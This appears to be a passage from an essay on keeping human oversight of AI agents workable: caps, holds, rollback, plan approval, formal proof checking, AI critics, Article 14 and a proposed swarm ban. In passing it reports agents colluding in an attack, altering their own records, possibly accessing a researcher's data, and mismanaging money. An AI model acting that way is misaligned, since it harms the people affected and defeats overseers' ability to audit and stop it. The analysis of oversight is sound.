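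## Preset limits, delays and decisions at a higher level

Approval prompts, summaries and triage all leave a person with more to judge when agents do more work. To avoid this, people can make decisions before an agent starts, make it wait before it does anything irreversible, or judge its plans and results instead of its steps. People still read at the same speed, but each decision either covers more of the agent's work or comes with more time to make it.

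### Limits set in advance

An agent's permissions are much like the pre-trade limits that trading firms use. They set in advance which kinds of action the agent may take without asking, such as editing files in one folder or connecting to one website. A user who answers 200 approval prompts a day at 15 seconds each would spend 50 minutes a day on them. Writing a rule that covers 150 of those prompts might take ten minutes, and it would save about 37 minutes every day afterwards.

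A user who writes a rule doesn't see the individual cases it will cover. A rule that lets an agent run a project's tests also lets it run whatever is in the test files, and the agent may have written those files itself. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents sent each other messages through a shared software server. Whoever gave them access to it probably thought of it as a place to get software.

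A person who sets a spending cap decides only how much money an AI agent may lose. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version ran a machine at the Wall Street Journal, where it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The losses were small because the agent controlled little money. A cap can keep losses small in a bigger business too, but it doesn't improve the agent's decisions. A ban on selling below cost would have stopped the sale of the cubes, but someone writing rules for the agent would be unlikely to foresee an order for live fish.

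A rate cap limits how many actions of one kind an agent may take per hour. An organization can match it to the speed of its staff:

rate cap = acceptable harm / response time

The response time runs from the first harmful action until somebody has stopped the agent. If a company can tolerate 100 wrong emails and its staff need an hour to respond, the cap is 100 emails an hour. At night, when nobody may notice for ten hours, the cap is 10 emails an hour. The company has to know its real response time, which it can measure with an unannounced drill.

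When each agent has its own cap, the total allowed rate grows with the number of agents. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and a cap of ten requests a minute for each would still have allowed 7,000 a minute. A shared cap for the whole group avoids this, but one busy agent can then use up the others' allowance.

No kind of cap prevents damage that takes a single action, such as emailing a customer list to a stranger. Caps also apply only to the agents of the organization that sets them. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organization governs every agent, platforms where several organizations agree on rules, and the open internet, where no central authority governs the agents. A company can cap its own agents' spending in all three, but it can slow down the agents they deal with only in the first.

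### Delays and undo

An organization can also have its software hold an action for a set time, during which a person can cancel it. The intervention window then lasts at least as long as the hold. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in 45 minutes, and each held action waits ten minutes while the agent does nothing else. Holding all 200 would add about 33 hours.

| Actions held | Time added | Total time |
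|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 33 hours | 34 hours |
| 10 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 2 hours 25 minutes |
| 2 | 20 minutes | 1 hour 5 minutes |

The delay is tolerable only if few actions need to be held, or if the agent can do other work in the meantime. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that effective oversight can undermine the main reason for using agents, which is that they work by themselves.

A hold also needs a rule for what happens when nobody responds. If the action goes ahead, a ten-minute hold at three in the morning achieves little. If the software cancels the action, the agent may stand idle until somebody wakes up. A person who gets fifty notices of held actions a day is effectively answering approval prompts again, with the added risk that ignoring one may count as approval.

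An undo option requires less human attention. If software keeps deleted files for 30 days, nobody has to review a deletion before it happens, and anyone who misses a file within the month can restore it. Somebody still has to notice a problem before the old copies expire, and the longer that takes, the more data is lost by restoring them. A shop that returns its database to last week's version loses a week of orders. Staging also lets an agent work without a check on each change. The agent changes a copy, and the changes reach the real system only after a person accepts them as a batch.

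Rollback, or returning a system to an earlier state, is also limited. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that it requires clearly defined safe states, and there may be none after an agent has taken a consequential and irreversible action. For example, if an agent has told a supplier a confidential price, restoring the company's records won't undo the disclosure.

They raise a related objection to kill switches. A switch that shuts a system down after certain events works only if somebody could specify those events in advance, and an agent acting alone in unfamiliar situations will often do something nobody anticipated. This is a good objection to a list of forbidden events, but a weaker one to broad triggers. The software that halted trading in Chicago in 2010 reacted to the size of the price movement, whatever its cause. Triggers for agents could similarly respond to an unusual number of deletions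 or an unusual amount of outgoing data, though they would miss a single harmful action that looks ordinary. A switch that a person presses by hand needs no list of triggers, but the person has to notice the harm first.

Mondaq's *AI Agents Shouldn’t Go Where Humans Cannot See* sorts agents by the complexity of their work and the seriousness of its consequences. If an agent that handles one person's mailbox makes a mistake, the person can usually recover, even if that means an embarrassing apology. Agents that arrange payments, act on the physical world or give regulated advice are at the high end of this scale. The article concludes that a human in the loop and a kill switch have become impossible in the cases that need them most, and recommends machine monitors that turn the agents' activity into warnings for people.

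Many organizations can sensibly let agents work quickly on whatever people can undo and hold the rest. Sorting the actions needs care because one action can change whether another can be undone. For example, once an agent has deleted the backups, any later deletion is permanent.

### Approving plans and rules

A person can also decide about larger pieces of work, such as a plan, which takes a few minutes to approve. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans, which suggests that many people use the chance to change course early. But the approval doesn't cover what the agent does afterwards, and agents drift from their plans.

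Software can close part of this gap by turning the plan into limits. If the plan lists six files that the agent will change, the software can block changes to any others or ask the user about them. Most plans also contain goals such as "improve the error handling", which no program can enforce, so the user still has to judge from the result whether they were met.

A rule such as "no customer data may leave the company" covers more than a plan does because it applies to every agent, so a mistake in it affects every agent too. People can take a week to think about the rule, and to find mistakes, the organization can run a draft on last month's records. Somebody then reads 30 actions that the draft would have blocked and 30 similar ones that it would have allowed, which takes an hour at a minute each. The test covers only situations like last month's, and it doesn't show how an agent will interpret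 words such as "authorized", which is where Anthropic's classifier often went wrong.

### Managers and auditors

Managers and financial auditors are responsible for far more work than they read, and most people accept this as a normal form of control. Low direct coverage might therefore be acceptable for agents too, but managers choose to read so little. If ten employees each write 2,000 words a day, their manager could read everything in 84 minutes, and can look into any of it when something seems wrong. Ten agents at the output assumed earlier would write more than 32 million words a day, far more than one person could read.

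Auditing is closer to overseeing agents, because a large company has too many transactions for anyone to read. Auditors test a sample, examine the company's controls and ask banks to confirm balances, since a company can falsify its own books more easily than its bank's records. Even so, auditors approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard for years before it collapsed in 2020, when €1.9 billion it claimed to hold turned out to be missing.

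Agents leave fuller records than employees do, but the records are useful to an auditor only if the agents can't alter them. Some agents altered their records in the Hugging Face incident.

Liability is harder to reproduce. An employee who cheats may lose a job or go to prison, and an auditor may lose the right to practice. A court can't punish an AI agent, so the deterrent has to act on the companies that make and use it. Gardhouse and colleagues note that harm can come from the interaction of a model, outside tools and deployment settings, which makes it hard to tell who is responsible.

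Auditing also depends on the audited process changing slowly. A sample of last month's invoices is informative about this month's because the same people follow the same procedures. If a company replaces the model behind its agents overnight, the sample no longer describes the current system. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, whereas a careless clerk's mistakes affect only that clerk's invoices. Giving a new model to a few agents first restores some of the stability but slows the upgrade.

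Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues, in *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise*, want companies to treat agents as workers, but they argue that traditional management frameworks will not work for something that is both a worker and a tool. Overseeing agents also differs from overseeing people because managers and auditors have usually done the work they oversee. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* describes a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them and may lose the feel for a strategic omission.

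### Results that a computer can check

In mathematics, a person can sometimes rely on a result without reading the argument for it. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recounts how Tom Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the most efficient way to pack spheres. His proof combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculations, and the journal's referees could not certify all of it after years of review. Hales then looked for a way to have a computer check it.

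A proof assistant is a program that checks whether each step of a proof written in a formal language follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Leonardo de Moura developed one such program, Lean, at Microsoft Research in 2013. A person still has to read the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses, and confirm that the proof adds no assumptions of its own. If these checks pass and Lean accepts the proof, the proof's length and its author's trustworthiness don't matter.

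Reading the statement takes care. Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) include no negatives, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a line that looks like ordinary arithmetic can mean something else. A theorem can also be true only because it applies to nothing. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is divisible by 7, since there are no even primes greater than 2. A similar flaw is easy to miss in a long definition.

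On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the 722 manuscripts form 372 families of related results and come from an evaluation of the model on about 4,000 problems. It also reports that the average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42 percent of the results came with a complete Lean proof, and that four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

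A rough calculation shows how much checking time the Lean proofs could save. Ten results that OpenAI released in August filled nearly 250 pages, or about 25 pages each. At that length, the 722 manuscripts would come to about 18,000 pages. A specialist who needs an hour per page would take about 3,000 six-hour days to check them. For the roughly 156 families with complete Lean proofs, specialists could instead check the formal statements, which would take 52 six-hour days at two hours per family. The other 216 families would still need a full reading.

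Some errors were found quickly. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed three manuscripts on 7 October, after someone identified a sign error, and revised fourteen others. The blogger thezvi points out in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the three came from a cluster without Lean proofs. Leech and colleagues add that repairs are normal in frontier mathematics.

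A Lean proof can also differ from the paper it accompanies. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge compared the two and found that they did not correspond. Hansen thinks that the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two distinct proofs. Lean's check therefore did not cover the argument that people read in the paper.

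Lean does not test whether a result is new or whether earlier work is properly credited. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the model behind the August release had formalized all ten of its arguments in Lean. Experts who read the paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing it.

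Several mathematicians care less about whether the proofs are correct than about whether anybody understands them. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) expects the ideas in the 372 families to lead to new results, some with practical value, once people understand them, and he wants to keep human understanding at the center of the field. Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner, warned in a lecture three days after the release that optimizing blindly for solved problems now harms mathematics in the long term. Many attendees at a Royal Society meeting on 29 October criticized how AI companies were handling their results, according to Hindustan Times, which describes the companies' papers as almost impenetrable to human readers. OpenAI is also holding back a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, until a committee of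 five physicists is convinced that it is correct. Reading the proof at an hour a page would take one person 191 six-hour days.

Few of the tasks people give to agents can be stated in a form that Lean could check. A programmer can specify exactly that a sorting program must return the same items in order, but most requests are far vaguer. A formal proof also covers only the result, so it is equally valid however the agents reached that result. The management scholar Tom Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, notes that OpenAI could not rule out that the agents behind the Navier–Stokes solution and its Lean proof had accessed the data of a researcher who was close to solving the problem.

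### AI critics

Where no program can check a result, another AI model can look for mistakes in it. This critic saves time if it points to something a person can confirm quickly. A person may need ten minutes to review a code change but only one to judge the claim "line 40 fails when the list is empty". In 2024, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of its GPT-4 model, to criticize code. CriticGPT caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported problems that did not exist. People who worked with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

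CriticGPT is long out of date, and the results with newer models are mixed. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the quality measures held steady as AI tools took over much of the reviewing, though they would have missed rare, serious harm. The later version of Anthropic's vending-machine experiment, which included a second agent in the role of chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's offices, but the same system then lost money at the Wall Street Journal. In the Hugging Face investigation, a second agent's check made a misleading account worse.

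Opponents of this approach object that it replaces a limit on reading with dependence on the AI critic. The reviewer can check the errors that the critic reports, and so discover its false alarms, but has no report to check when the critic misses an error.

Debate, a proposal from AI safety research, is meant to reduce this dependence by having two models argue against each other. Suppose one model defends an argument with 1,024 steps and states what should be true halfway through. Its opponent says which half contains an error, and they repeat this with that half. After ten rounds a single step remains (2¹⁰ = 1,024), and the person judges only that step. The method requires an argument that divides into separate steps and an opponent able to find a real error. Two copies of the same model may overlook the same error.

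Another doubt concerns the assumption that checking work is easier than producing it, which thezvi points out is not always true. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about the company's attempts at ten research problems in February, acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

People who favor AI critics can fairly answer that everyone relies on delegates, and that an organization can test a model with thousands of planted errors, which no employee would tolerate. This is convincing for known kinds of error. For kinds of harm nobody thought to plant, a critic has the same weakness as the filters used in triage.

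### Article 14 of the AI Act

The European Union requires companies that develop and sell high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, as of 27 July 2026, overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the system's output. They must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

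Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires two competent people to separately confirm a remote biometric identification, such as a face match from a camera, before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some uses in policing, migration and border control. The article has no other staffing requirement. It sets no maximum number of cases per overseer and no minimum time per case, though oversight measures must be proportionate to the risks and the system's autonomy.

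These duties do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The first group includes systems used in areas such as employment, education and critical infrastructure, and the second includes systems in products such as lifts and toys, according to the European Commission.

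On a strict reading, Article 14 could limit how fast agents act. If an agent acts too fast for anyone to oversee it effectively, the provider would have to slow it down, hold its riskier actions or keep it off the market. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the law will work this way. In their view, it rests on the naive assumptions that overseers can follow an agent's behavior in real time and that stopping or reversing its actions is technically feasible.

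They also identify a gap between the duties of the provider and those of the deployer, the organization that uses the system. The provider must build in oversight measures or specify them for the deployer. The deployer must assign competent people, monitor the system and suspend it when certain risks arise, but the law does not clearly require it to carry out the measures the provider specifies. Most providers assess their own compliance before they sell a system. Many agents fall outside Article 14, because whether a system is classified as high-risk depends mainly on its purpose.

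The World Economic Forum article adds that regulation can guarantee that a person can intervene, but not that the person can still tell when to. It proposes that the rules require overseers to demonstrate that they can override the system. A planted-error test would be one way to do this, and it would also show how many cases an overseer can handle before the catch rate falls.

### The proposal to outlaw large swarms

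In September 2026, Davenport proposed a much simpler rule, a legal ban on large swarms of agents. He supports using agents in general but thinks a human can stay in the loop only with a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten". Above that, in his view, no person or group can keep track of what the agents do. His examples of large swarms include the 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident and the roughly 10,000 that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem. He also cites a Google DeepMind article that relies on agents to monitor one another but describes how to do this as an important unsolved problem.

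A cap on the number of agents would stop the growth of V, the volume of work, which no assistance can do, and would make it harder for hundreds of agents to coordinate an attack. It would also have considerable drawbacks. Some of OpenAI's researchers already run more agents than that, and Davenport himself has said, according to MIT Sloan, that keeping a human in the loop undermines the productivity advantage expected from agents. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* lists hospital administration and biomedical research among the legitimate uses of swarms.

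Davenport gives no measurement to support the figure of ten. Under the earlier assumptions, reading everything that ten agents write would take about 380 full-time readers, so even a group within his limit writes far more than one person can read. Nearly all the results in the October mathematics release came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. If so, a ban on swarms would not have spared mathematicians any of that reading. The single-agent claim comes from OpenAI, and the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, recommends treating it as unverified until others can use the model to replicate the results.

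Lawmakers would also have to define a swarm. CBS News describes one as a group of AI systems that work together toward a shared goal. By that definition, 4,000 agents that each work alone on a different problem are not a swarm, although they give people as much to check as a swarm would. An agent can also start short-lived helpers to do parts of its task, and lawmakers would have to decide whether these count.

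Criminals would ignore the ban, and Davenport mentions an Anthropic report that hackers already use swarms to investigate targets and build malicious software. Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst, in *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, discuss a different kind of swarm, the fake social media accounts that spread misinformation. They reject a ban on these and prefer continuous monitoring for coordinated behavior. Their argument applies more to hostile users than to AI companies, which regulators can identify and inspect.

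Limiting what agents may do would match the danger better than limiting how many there are. Ten thousand agents that can only read medical papers and can't contact one another need less oversight than a single agent that can make payments. Limits on permissions are harder to enforce, though, because an inspector can count agents more easily than judge whether each one has only the permissions its task requires.
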